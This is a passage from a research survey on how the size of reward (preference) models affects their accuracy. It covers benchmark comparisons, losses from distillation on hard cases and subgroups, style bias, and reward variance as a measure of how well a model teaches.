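Each final model's score below is the average of seven scores from six public test sets, with the two parts of PPE counted separately.

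| Base model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| Best earlier model (INF-ORM, Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 73.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats the 70-billion-parameter model on five of the seven scores. It loses by 4.8 points on RewardBench and by 8.2 points on the harder RewardBench 2.

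Within the Qwen3 series, the average falls slowly at first. It drops 1.5 points from 8 to 4 billion parameters and 2.6 from 4 to 1.7 billion. From 1.7 to 0.6 billion it drops another 4.3, or nearly 3 points per halving. The older InternLM2 series follows the same pattern in Liu and colleagues' tests, averaging 67.1 at 20 billion parameters, 65.2 at 7 billion and 58.8 at 1.8 billion. The loss is therefore small from 8 to 4 billion parameters, but not from 2 billion to half a billion.

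The choice of base model can matter as much as size. The table's two 8-billion-parameter models, a Llama and a Qwen3, are 6.5 points apart, which is more than the gap between the Qwen3 models with 8 and 1.7 billion parameters. Among the other base models Liu and colleagues trained on the same pairs, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters averaged 76.3, slightly above the 75.4 of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. The measured loss therefore depends on which large model is used for comparison, and the smallest Qwen3 model is 8.4 points behind the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but 14.9 points behind the Llama.

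A small model still gets most of its ability to judge from its training data. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 ordinary chat models with at most 8 billion parameters to act as judges on four of RewardBench 2's domains. Depending on the prompt, the models picked the best of four answers 17% to 21% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 16.2% when it rated the answers one at a time. The Skywork preference model built on the same base model averages 62.3% on the same four domains.

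### How much of the result comes from size

INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 80,000 pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The Skywork models had about 325 times as many. Because the models differ in both size and training data, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either.

Extra training data can hide the accuracy a preference model loses by being smaller. Extrapolating Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 fit far beyond the range they measured, shrinking a model from 70 to 1.7 billion parameters would lower its accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and training it on 325 times as much data would raise it by 9.2. The two models would nearly tie even if size still mattered as much as it did in 2020.

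Liu and colleagues' results also include two models that differ mainly in size. INF-ORM was trained on 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, with an added GPT-4o label for how much better the winning answer is. Skywork AI had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on that dataset, and both models start from Llama 3.1. INF-ORM, which has about nine times as many parameters, averages 73.8, and the Skywork model averages 69.1. The smaller model therefore loses 4.7 points, or 1.5 points per halving of size, not far from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.8.

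Liu and colleagues' averages make it possible to compare the effects of data, size and base model:

| What changes | Models compared | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Llama 8B on 80,000 old pairs and on 26 million new ones | 16.7 |
| Size, with slightly different labels | Llama 8B and Llama 70B on the old pairs | 4.7 |
| Size | Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B on the new pairs | 4.1 |
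| Base model | Qwen3 8B and Llama 8B on the new pairs | 6.5 |

These figures support the claim that data can matter more than size, but they do not show that size matters little. A developer who already has good data can use it to train a model of any size, and the choice of size then makes a difference of four or five points. Liu and colleagues did not train a 70-billion-parameter model on the new pairs, so the 73.8 is not an estimate of what a large model could reach with them.

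In some comparisons on equal data, the small model loses little accuracy. *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that the first Skywork preference models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, shared their data and training objective. Liu and colleagues give their average scores as 70.1 and 70.5. In the next version, the gap grew to 2.1 points. But the smaller model starts from Llama and the larger one from Gemma, so a better base may offset part of the effect of size.

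A cleaner design gives the same labelled pairs to models from one family. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter preference model labels up to 300,000 pairs, and Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learn from them. The main result, which concerns data rather than model size, is that the improvement a developer can get by optimising answers against the student grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the amount of optimisation is not the limit. A developer starting from 300,000 comparisons would need about 14 times as many to increase that improvement by a tenth. Adding labels of the same quality therefore makes up for a smaller model only slowly, which is another reason the case for small models depends on better labels.

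### Overlap between training and test data

A small model could also score well because its training data contain the test questions. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt. They later searched the prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to discard false matches, and found no contamination.

Such checks can miss reworded questions, and they do not rule out training data that resemble the tests. Resemblance alone can raise a score. Liu and colleagues trained a preference model only on a public set of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. It scored 69.4% on the part of PPE drawn from the same website, higher than with any other public dataset they tried, but its average over the seven scores was only 61.7. A collection drawn from more than 40 public sources may well include data that resemble most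 public tests.

This would help the Skywork models against INF-ORM, which was trained on much less data. It is less likely to hide the effect of size within the Skywork series, because all of those models were trained on the same pairs and larger models usually memorise better.

Liu and colleagues also tested three of their models on an internal set of human judgments. The 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with people 71.0% of the time, the 4-billion-parameter model 75.6% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 81.2%. GPT-4o, a much larger model prompted as a judge, agreed 74.3% of the time. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averages 4.8 points more than GPT-4o on the public tests, but it is 3.3 points behind on the internal set.

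*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also reports a test on RewardBench 2 answers relabelled by ArmoRM, an older 8-billion-parameter preference model. The Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters score 64.7%, 69.0%, 71.2% and 72.0%, so as the models shrink, accuracy again falls slowly at first and faster below 2 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also scores 72.0%, so its large lead over the Qwen3 model of the same size disappears. Part of that lead may be specific to the public tests. But ArmoRM is much less accurate than either model on those tests, and its labels may be too poor to distinguish between them.

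### TinyRM

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tried far smaller models, with 150 million or 400 million parameters. They start from ModernBERT, an encoder, meaning a language model that reads text in both directions instead of only from left to right. The prompt contains both answers and ends with a statement that the better one is choice "blank", which the encoder fills in with 0 or 1. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model on all three.

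| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| 400M, all domains | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400-million-parameter specialists score only 4.6 points below a model 175 times the size of each one, and slightly above it on reasoning. Pan raised the chat score to 83.9% by first finetuning the encoder on conversations, which suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from the base model's lack of training on dialogue.

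Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. Ordinary preference models score each answer separately, whereas TinyRM reads both at once, which may make small differences easier to spot. This also makes TinyRM less useful, because it does not give each answer its own score. Choosing the best of 32 answers in a knockout would take 31 comparisons, each with two answers to read, and reinforcement learning would need some way to turn the comparisons into scores. Pan argues that developers could design their systems around this.

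The specialists also benefit because each RewardBench prompt can go straight to the right specialist, whereas a chat service would have to work out the category itself. The single model trained on all domains scores 75.6%, almost 11 points below the specialists of the same size and below even the 150-million-parameter specialists. Pan also tried merging the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model did not perform well in every domain.

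Bai and colleagues had seen a related weakness in small models. When they gave harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in their 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in their 52-billion-parameter one. A very small model seems to have trouble learning several kinds of preference at once.

Better data can reduce this problem. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model covers all the domains, scores each answer separately, and still reaches 85.2% on RewardBench. It is 50% larger than Pan's all-domain model, but it scores nearly 10 points higher, a much bigger gap than either early fit would predict from size alone.

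### Small preference models in 2026

Newer work has produced more small models that match larger ones, often on a narrow task. *CodeScaler* (2026) introduces preference models for computer code with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They score 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 81.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The 4-billion-parameter CodeScaler model therefore scores only 1.2 points below the one twice its size. The gap grows to 4.4 points when the two models choose the best of eight programs, where the average benchmark score is 44.2 with the larger model and 39.8 with the smaller.

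*WildReward* (2026) also supports the emphasis on data. Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned from user feedback in real conversations instead of from annotated pairs, and they outperform 70-billion-parameter preference models on public tests. The larger WildReward model consistently beats the smaller one, so size still helps when the data source is the same.

Larger preference models are not always more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter preference model outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one trained with the same method, and attributes this to an unusually strong base model. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can pick the answer that suits a particular person, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Skywork models score within 1.3 points of each other in all three subject areas. The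 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scores 3 to 8 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter version. Even Gemini 3 Flash scores below 76% in every area, so the test may depend on knowledge of individual tastes that larger models also lack.

A small model can also be good enough for a particular use. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes a system that combines several attempts at a question, weighting them by preference scores, and declines to answer if the evidence is too weak. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with the 3-billion-parameter one changed the accuracy of the answers it gave by about two points or less in most reported cases, and accuracy was sometimes higher with the smaller model.

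The comparison with the greatest difference in size concerns search agents, language models that look up information and write answers from it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tests how well models judge whether the evidence supports their answers. A specialised 4-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right label 73.5% of the time. A 295-billion-parameter model at a low reasoning setting reached 75.4%, at 3.7 times the cost. The small model's mistakes were also less severe. It scored 0.705, against 0.653 for the large model, on a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more heavily.

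An 8-billion-parameter model trained by distillation was 3.1 points less accurate than a 120-billion-parameter model, but it too did better on the measure that penalises large errors. The distilled model had one serious weakness, which was that it approved essentially everything on one of the checks that depend on meaning. A further stage of reinforcement learning corrected this.

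## The view that the loss falls on hard cases and hard domains

A preference model that loses three points of accuracy on average may lose three points on every kind of question, or thirty points on a tenth of the questions and nothing on the rest. People who distrust small preference models expect the loss to fall mostly on questions that need factual knowledge and on pairs in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one. A developer who reads only the average would miss this.

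### The Skywork averages broken down

The Qwen3 models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series allow a fair test because they differ mainly in size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's average score is 8.4 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter model's. Liu and colleagues also give separate scores for the parts of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, where the gaps range from under 2 points to almost 39.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gap |
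|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 90.3 | 91.9 | 1.6 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 78.0 | 85.7 | 7.7 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 54.8 | 70.1 | 15.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 71.6 | 77.0 | 5.4 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise instruction following | 40.0 | 49.1 | 9.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 84.4 | 94.0 | 9.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 79.4 | 96.4 | 17.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 58.2 | 79.8 | 21.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | 34.0 | 72.9 | 38.9 |

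The three RM-Bench levels differ only in answer style, so subject matter cannot explain why the gap grows from 1.6 to 15.3 points. On Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, the 0.6-billion-parameter model does little better than guessing.

The RewardBench 2 gaps are harder to interpret because the best-of-four format magnifies differences between models. If the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, the two Factuality scores would correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 84% and 93%, and the two Math scores to about 89% and 92%. The gap on Factuality would still be several times the gap on Math. Some of the 38.9-point gap on Ties comes from its stricter scoring rule.

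Most of the loss on hard cases and domains appears below 4 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trails the 8-billion one by 2.2 points on Hard, 2.5 on Factuality and 5.5 on Ties. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gaps are 10.4, 14.0 and 24.2 points.

Which subjects lose the most accuracy also depends on the base model. In the Qwen3 series, Math has the smallest RewardBench 2 gap, and the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter models both score 82.1% on JudgeBench's 56 mathematics pairs. But the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama scores 59.6% on RewardBench 2's Math, 18 points below the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Factuality and Ties have large gaps in both families. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new student will be weak in the same subjects as an existing small model from another family.

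### Three patterns in WorldPM

*WorldPM* covers a wider range of sizes. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes in each pair as the winner. No teacher labelled the pairs, so the experiment measures the effect of size without any effect of distillation. The researchers tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve other test sets during training and found different patterns in three groups of tests.

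The adversarial tests use otherwise attractive answers with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off topic. The loss on these tests fell steadily with more data at every model size, and larger models did better.

The models differed more sharply on objective tests, which have a right answer that a program or an answer key can check. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction following, but its loss rose with more data on another coding test and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise to any of the six.

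Subjective tests measure the preferences of Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4. More data did not help any of the models on these tests, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did not differ notably. Someone who compared the two only on these tests could easily conclude that the larger model is no better.

The rise on GPQA is a rise in loss, which does not prove that accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues also finetuned the two larger models on ordinary preference datasets and reported accuracy. For each dataset, they trained one version from the forum-trained model and one from the plain base model. The versions below started from the plain base model and were finetuned on the largest dataset, with about 800,000 pairs, so they most resemble ordinary preference models. The final column gives the gap after a correction for style, and all gaps were calculated from unrounded scores.

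| Test | 7B | 72B | Gap | Gap after style correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat (planted factual errors) | 57.0 | 77.1 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 76.0 | 87.5 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| PPE general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.6 | 78.5 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| RM-Bench code | 61.4 | 71.9 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| OffsetBias (attractive wrong answers) | 73.5 | 83.2 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| PPE coding (MBPP-Plus) | 72.0 | 81.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
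| RewardBench Chat Hard | 66.0 | 74.1 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| PPE science (GPQA) | 56.8 | 62.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| PPE votes from Chatbot Arena | 65.5 | 67.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| PPE instruction following (IFEval) | 61.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| RMB helpfulness | 77.6 | 78.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| PPE mathematics (MATH) | 78.8 | 79.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| RewardBench Safety | 86.0 | 84.2 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| RMB harmlessness | 66.8 | 63.7 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
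| RM-Bench requests to refuse | 95.8 | 88.7 | −7.0 | −1.8 |

Across the 18 tests that Wang and colleagues ran, the 7-billion-parameter model averages 4.7 points behind. This includes a 20-point deficit on planted factual errors and a 7-point lead on requests that a chat model should refuse.

A test's subject is a poor guide to the size of the gap. Both mathematics tests draw their problems from the MATH collection, yet the gap is 11.5 points on one and 0.3 on the other. The right and wrong answers in the two tests came from different models, which seems to matter more than the subject.

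The larger model's poor results on safety are harder to explain. The 72-billion-parameter model in the table was not trained on forum votes, which Wang and colleagues suspect make models overcautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The finetuning dataset may be responsible instead, because with two others both sizes scored between 68% and 70% on RMB's harmlessness pairs. Perhaps the larger model learned more thoroughly what counts as a safe answer in this dataset.

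### Reliance on length and formatting

The style correction helps explain what the smaller model lacks. For each test, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the model's margin and from four differences in style (length, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages):

corrected margin = α × margin + β × style differences

If a model's scores favor length too much, the fit gives length a negative weight to cancel the excess. On the planted factual errors, the correction raises the 7-billion-parameter model from 57.0% to 82.2% and the 72-billion one from 77.1% to 85.7%. The smaller model's scores evidently held much of the information needed to spot the errors, but its style preference outweighed that information. Because the fit uses the test labels, it can also pick up a chance link between length and correctness, so the remaining 3.5-point gap may be smaller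 than the true one.

Correcting for style leaves the gap almost unchanged, at about 11 points, on RM-Bench mathematics and MMLU-Pro. The smaller model seems to lack knowledge or skill in these areas, which a style correction cannot provide.

Wang and colleagues also studied how reliance on style develops by measuring how strongly each model's verdicts on held-out forum pairs correlated with length and amount of formatting. The correlation was stronger for the models than for the human voters, and it weakened as the models grew and were trained on more data. Accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won reached 82% very early in training and stayed about level. On pairs where the shorter answer won, it started at 57% and rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

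Longer answers win more often, so a model can lower its loss quickly by learning to prefer them. To also get pairs right when the shorter answer wins, it has to learn features that work for both kinds of pair, which takes more data or a larger model. The hard-label student in the RM-Distiller experiments probably learned to prefer longer answers too.

### Clear preferences and near-ties

One might expect small models to lose most on the pairs that people also find difficult. The available figures suggest the opposite.

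Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, compared pairs of answers and recorded how much better the preferred one was. The preference model for helpfulness picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% marked "better", 60.9% marked "slightly better" and 54.7% marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Its average accuracy was 63.2%, close to the figure for "slightly better", so weak preferences must have made up much of the test.

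Near-ties shrink the measured gap between two models, since neither can do much better than guess on them. If they make up half of a test, a gap of ten points on the clear half becomes five points overall. *Llama 2* says that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

*Llama 2* does not break these figures down by model size, but a replication of OpenAI's summarisation project does. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained preference models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each, on the same 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Accuracy on held-out data was 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% respectively. The paper also reports accuracy for each confidence rating the labellers gave.

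| Labeller's rating | 1B | 6.9B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 67.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 7.1 |

The replication describes a rating of 1 as very low confidence and the models' high accuracy there as odd. The figures make more sense if 1 means that one summary is clearly better, 9 means that the other is, and middle ratings are near-ties. That would also explain why no pair has a rating of 5. On this reading, the smallest model loses 7 to 10 points on the clearest pairs and only 1 or 2 on near-ties. The overall gap of 6.1 points would then understate the loss on pairs where people have a definite preference.

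The gap also varies between batches of labels and sometimes reverses. The 1-billion-parameter model is 14.5 points behind the 6.9-billion-parameter model on one batch, where it does no better than chance, and 2.6 points ahead on another.

The replication's results look more alarming when the preference models are compared with an outside judge. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge the pairs and measured how often each preference model agreed with it. The largest model agreed 76.7% of the time, the middle one 72.6% and the smallest close to 40%. The smallest model is only 4.1 points less accurate than the middle one but agrees with GPT-3.5 over 30 points less often.

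Agreement with GPT-3.5 below 50% is strange for a model that matches human labels 62.8% of the time. If GPT-3.5 also matches those labels more than half the time, and the two models' errors are unrelated, they should agree on more than half the pairs. The smallest model and GPT-3.5 must therefore err on different pairs more often than they would by chance. This is good evidence that the smallest model learned different preferences, as the replication concludes. It does not show that the model makes 30 points more mistakes, because GPT-3.5 is itself an unreliable judge.

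### Distilled judges on unfamiliar tests

LLM judges finetuned on a stronger model's judgments provide a related test. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, three of which were trained on judgments from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On their own test sets, the judges did about as well as GPT-4. JudgeLM, for example, scored 82.4% and GPT-4 scored 84.2%. But GPT-4 had also labelled JudgeLM's test set, so JudgeLM's score measures agreement with its teacher.

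The finetuned judges did much worse elsewhere. LLMBar contains four adversarial sets, which pair a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better. The finetuned judges averaged 25% to 31% across the four sets, and GPT-4 averaged 73%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, they scored 53% to 70% against GPT-4's 93.5%. On multi-turn conversations, which none of them had seen in training, they scored 49% to 55% against GPT-4's 67%.

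Some of these failures would not affect a preference model, which always scores answers separately and is never prompted to compare two. Prometheus, a judge trained to grade one answer at a time, picked the right winner only 24.6% of the time when prompted to compare two answers. When it graded each answer separately and a program compared the grades, its accuracy was 54.2%.

The bias towards attractive answers also appears in a much smaller model. Huang, Qu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge, to output a verdict without writing text. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, about a point below JudgeLM. On LLMBar's adversarial sets it averaged about 40%, which is better than the judges but still below chance.

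They conclude from such results that finetuning turns a judge into a narrow classifier fitted to one dataset. Three differently built models trained on JudgeLM's data scored 83 to 85 against each other on a 100-point measure of how closely their predictions agreed. None scored above about 65 against GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had labeled their training data.

However, the comparison does not separate the effects of size and training. The judges started from 2023 base models far weaker than GPT-4, and nobody trained a model of GPT-4's size on the same narrow data. *JudgeLM* (2023) also claims the opposite, that a specialised judge can surpass its GPT-4 teacher on some benchmarks. Its two examples are its own validation set and the test set of PandaLM, a similar judge, so they do not show how such judges perform on unfamiliar material.

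*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tests the same weakness over time. All the fine-tuned judges did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. Most also had trouble judging answers from models newer than those in their training data, but found answers from older models relatively easy. A student that matches its teacher at release may therefore fall behind as the chat models it scores improve, and testing it on held-out data from the original collection would not reveal this.

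A judge's uncertainty partly predicts these failures. When Huang, Qu and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases on which JudgeLM was least confident, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%.

### Subgroups

The best-known evidence that compression can hurt particular groups comes from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed up to 90% of the weights from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but changed the relative accuracy of 170 classes by a statistically significant amount. Removing 90% lowered the average by 4.1 points and affected 637 classes. About 50 classes would pass their significance test by chance, so the 68 classes affected after removing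 30% of the weights are weak evidence, but 637 is far more than chance would produce.

The images on which the pruned and full networks disagreed were hard for the full network too. It classified 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images and for 9% of the others. Some of the apparent loss on hard cases therefore came from bad labels, which may also happen with preference data. But the loss also fell on rare groups. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that, among photographs of celebrities, the images whose classification changed under compression disproportionately showed attributes that were rare in the data.

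*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared each distilled student with the same network trained on the original labels. On ImageNet, with a 34-layer teacher and an 18-layer student, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.15 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 3.6 points. On a dataset for predicting people's incomes, it raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy for Asian men by 5.9 points and for Black women by 2.4 points.

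Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong. The student copied those errors and sometimes amplified them, while the original labels would have corrected them. However, on CIFAR-100, an easier image collection with 100 classes, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points. When the researchers removed training images to make some classes rare, distillation lowered worst-class accuracy by 1.5 points.

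Training settings also matter. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that a higher distillation temperature made students fairer, sometimes fairer than their teachers. The tests included a language model distilled to detect hate speech.

These models are all classifiers, so the percentages do not transfer to preference models, but the mechanism could. If a teacher confidently marks down good answers in a certain dialect, its labels will train the student to do the same. Even a student that matches the teacher's average accuracy would then treat speakers of that dialect worse than a small model trained on human labels would.

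### Whether targeted data can close the gap

Defenders of small models reply that poor accuracy in a domain is a sign of missing training data. On this view, a developer who finds a weak domain can collect more preference pairs from it and train the small model on them.

The Skywork results support this for reliance on style. An earlier Skywork model, built on Llama with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.3% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, and training the same base on the new data raised the score to 86.5%. The new 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 54.8% on these comparisons, slightly above the 54.0% of the older 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. It also beats INF-ORM on RewardBench 2's Math section, 71.6% to 69.9%.

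Better data did not make up for small size on every test. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 58.2% on Factuality, against 74.1% for INF-ORM, and 34.0% on Ties, against 86.2%. Larger models also benefit from the new data. On the Hard comparisons, the new 1-billion-parameter Llama model scores 57.8%, almost 29 points below the 8-billion-parameter version trained on the same pairs.

The finetuned models of Wang and colleagues show a similar division. Starting from the forum-trained models instead of the plain base gave both sizes 15 million additional pairs. The gap between 7 and 72 billion parameters then fell from 20.2 to 8.9 points on planted factual errors and from 9.6 to 1.4 on OffsetBias, but only from 11.0 to 9.1 on general knowledge, and it rose from 5.4 to 6.7 on GPQA. The forum pairs were not aimed at these domains, so this is an imperfect test of the reply. Still, more data helped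 the smaller model catch up mainly where attractive answers had misled it, and much less where it needed to know the subject.

This difference fits how preference models learn. A few thousand well-chosen pairs can teach a model that length is no sign of quality, because the lesson is the same for every prompt. Pairs about individual facts teach mostly those facts, so the rest of the student's knowledge has to come from its base model. If a small base model has too little knowledge of chemistry to recognise a wrong answer, training it on pairs of chemistry answers labelled by preference will help little.

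Targeted repair has also had some success after distillation. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, used small preference datasets to adjust distilled language models with 120 to 760 million parameters, while penalising changes to their behaviour on other text. The models' measured preference for ethical over unethical answers improved by 5% to 9%, and for true over false answers by 2% to 5%. Their ability to predict ordinary text worsened by at most 1.6%. These are text-writing models, not preference models. The improvements are relative to the distilled model, so they do not show how much of the gap to the teacher was closed.

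Lukasik and colleagues tried to reduce the loss on subgroups by giving the teacher's labels less weight, and the original labels more, on classes where the teacher did badly. On the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% without distillation, 0.9% with it and 4.2% with the adjusted weights. On a version of ImageNet with rare classes, the adjustment did not recover the loss on the hundred worst classes. The method also requires correctly labelled held-out examples from every class to identify where the teacher fails. A developer of preference models would likewise need human labels for each domain or group of users, which distillation was supposed to make unnecessary.

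## The view that accuracy is the wrong yardstick

Some researchers think accuracy is the wrong way to judge a student. The purpose of a preference model is to improve a language model, so they would judge the student by the language model it helps produce. Developers who expect distillation to lose little accuracy and those who worry about hard cases both judge it by accuracy instead. By the researchers' standard, a student can be a better choice than its teacher even if it is less accurate, or a worse choice even if it is equally accurate.

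### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the clearest argument for this view. (The "teacher" in their title is the preference model, and its pupil is the language model.) Their argument concerns the spread of the scores, which accuracy ignores. They measure it with the reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

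Reward variance is calculated over the answers that one language model writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the preference model's scores for two such answers drawn at random. Answers that the language model would almost never write hardly affect it, so the same preference model can have a high reward variance with one language model and a low one with another.

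Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C to a prompt with equal probability, and two preference models score them:

| | A | B | C | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | 0.167 |
| Narrow model | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Wide model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.167 |

The narrow model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores barely differ. The wide model wrongly puts C above B. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update changes an answer's logit, the number from which the language model computes the answer's probability, in proportion to

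probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

For A, this is 0.003 with the narrow model and 0.167 with the wide one, 50 times as much. The wide model also wrongly makes B less likely, but the average true quality still rises 25 times as fast at first. Both models would eventually lead the language model to A, but speed matters because developers usually stop after a few passes over the prompts.

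Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise average true quality by a fixed amount is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate preference model can be arbitrarily slower at raising true quality than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second proof assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable logit for every answer.

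A developer could widen the gaps between the narrow model's scores by multiplying them by 50. Razin and colleagues allow for this by putting all preference models on a common scale before comparing them. Algorithms such as GRPO also divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would turn the narrow model's scores into +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same values the true qualities would give. But real scores contain errors, which the division also enlarges. If a preference model can hardly distinguish the answers to a prompt, dividing by a tiny standard deviation mostly amplifies noise.

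Compressed scores have caused trouble in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an LLM judge to supply rewards for GRPO. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the scores for each prompt covered only about a quarter of the available range. Comparing each answer with a reference answer worked better. The report also tried rewards based on the judge's preference logits, which had the opposite fault and gave almost the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent differences in quality.

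### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as a gold model, meaning a preference model treated as the truth. They trained five preference models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs written by the language model they planned to improve, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also made an artificial model by shrinking the gold model's margins without changing its rankings.

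| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers in training | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold model with shrunken margins | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

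After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset's answers. Training on the gold model with shrunken margins improved quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models raised the gold model's score faster than training on the gold model itself.

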